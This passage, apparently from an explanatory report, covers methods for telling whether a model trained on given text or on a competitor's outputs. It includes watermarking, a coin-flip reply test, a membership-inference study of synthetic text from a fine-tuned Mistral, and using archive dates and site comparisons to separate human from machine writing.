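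The autoencoder test cannot tell the original model's images from the copy's, because the two models share a decoder. The method therefore computes each image's log-probability under both models and treats the two values as the coordinates of a point. It does the same for new images generated by each model, then assigns a disputed image to the group whose points it fits better. The same comparison is possible for text, but it requires token probabilities from both models, and a company that suspects a competitor normally has them only for its own model.

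Companies can prepare for a sounder test by watermarking their replies, which makes any model that trains on enough of them favor certain words. Without a watermark, a company could generate two replies to each prompt, send one at random and store the other. This is the same coin-flip test that an owner could run with two versions of each article. A suspect model that never trained on the replies would have only about a one in 30,000 chance of assigning a higher probability to the sent reply in at least 5,200 of 10,000 pairs. Such a result would show that the replies were in the training data, but not who put them there, because customers may have posted them online. The company would also need the suspect model's token probabilities, and the two replies to a short factual prompt would often be identical.

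### Traces that pass through synthetic text

Organisations sometimes publish synthetic text in place of private records, believing that it reveals nothing about the records. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues tested this in *The Canary's Echo* (ICML 2025). They took collections of film reviews, news items and sentence pairs, chose test passages at random from a pool of 1,000, and inserted each one 12 times. They then fine-tuned the open model Mistral 7B on each collection and used it to generate a synthetic collection of the same size.

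The auditor sees only the synthetic text. From it the auditor builds a very simple language model, which predicts each word from the one before it by counting pairs, and computes:

- score(x) = probability of x under the word-pair model / average of the same probability for reference models

Each reference model is a Mistral tuned on the same data with a different random choice of test passages, and also generates a synthetic collection. The best AUCs from the synthetic text were 0.74 for film reviews, 0.68 for news and 0.77 for sentence pairs. With access to the tuned model, AUCs ranged from 0.89 to almost 1. A passage had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as easy to detect from the synthetic text as from the model.

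The signal does not come from copying. In one run with 50-word passages, hardly any eight-word sequence from a passage occurred in the synthetic text, whether or not the model had trained on that passage. About 29.6 of a passage's word pairs occurred there if the model had trained on it, compared with 28.0 if it had not. Passages in very unusual wording are the easiest to detect with access to the model, but they became undetectable from its output because a model seldom writes the odd text it has memorized. Passages with an ordinary opening and an unusual ending were easier to detect from the output.

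These AUCs would not support an accusation about a single text. In a related run, the test found only 4% to 10% of the inserted passages at a false positive rate of 1%, even though the auditor had reference models trained on nearly the same data. When the researchers tuned Mistral with differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one text can influence the model, the AUC fell to about 0.5.

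In the experiment, the word-pair model trained only on another model's output, yet it gave passages it had not trained on a slightly higher probability if the other model had trained on them. A distilled model might do the same with a novel its teacher trained on, so a membership test on the distilled model could respond to the novel even though it was not in that model's own training data.

### What dates and records add

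Language models capable of writing a convincing web page barely existed before 2022, so an archived copy from 2019 is close to proof that a person wrote the text, no matter how predictable it is. A score computed from the text alone can't provide evidence this strong. Some early machine text, such as GPT-2's, reached the web, and Visokay and colleagues point out that counting it as human makes their estimate slightly too low.

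An auditor can also compare a source's newer text with its older text. He and Govindan took 34,172 sites that had pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release. On 4,774 of them, the Binoculars scores had shifted clearly towards machine writing. When they shuffled the dates within each site, only about 334 sites showed such a shift. A site's subject and template often stay the same over the years, so comparing a site with itself removes many causes of false alarms.

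The archive's date is more reliable than the date printed on a page, which a publisher can falsify. The age of a web address doesn't show when its current content was written. CGS.org belonged to a non-profit organisation in 1997 and later carried generic posts on topics ranging from weather to tattoos.

If a text first appeared after 2022, its date cannot show that a person wrote it. The author may have drafts, or, if a model wrote the text, the model's company may have a log of the output. For synthetic text that a developer generated for its own training, the best evidence is the developer's record of which model wrote which documents. An outsider would need the developer's cooperation to see that record.
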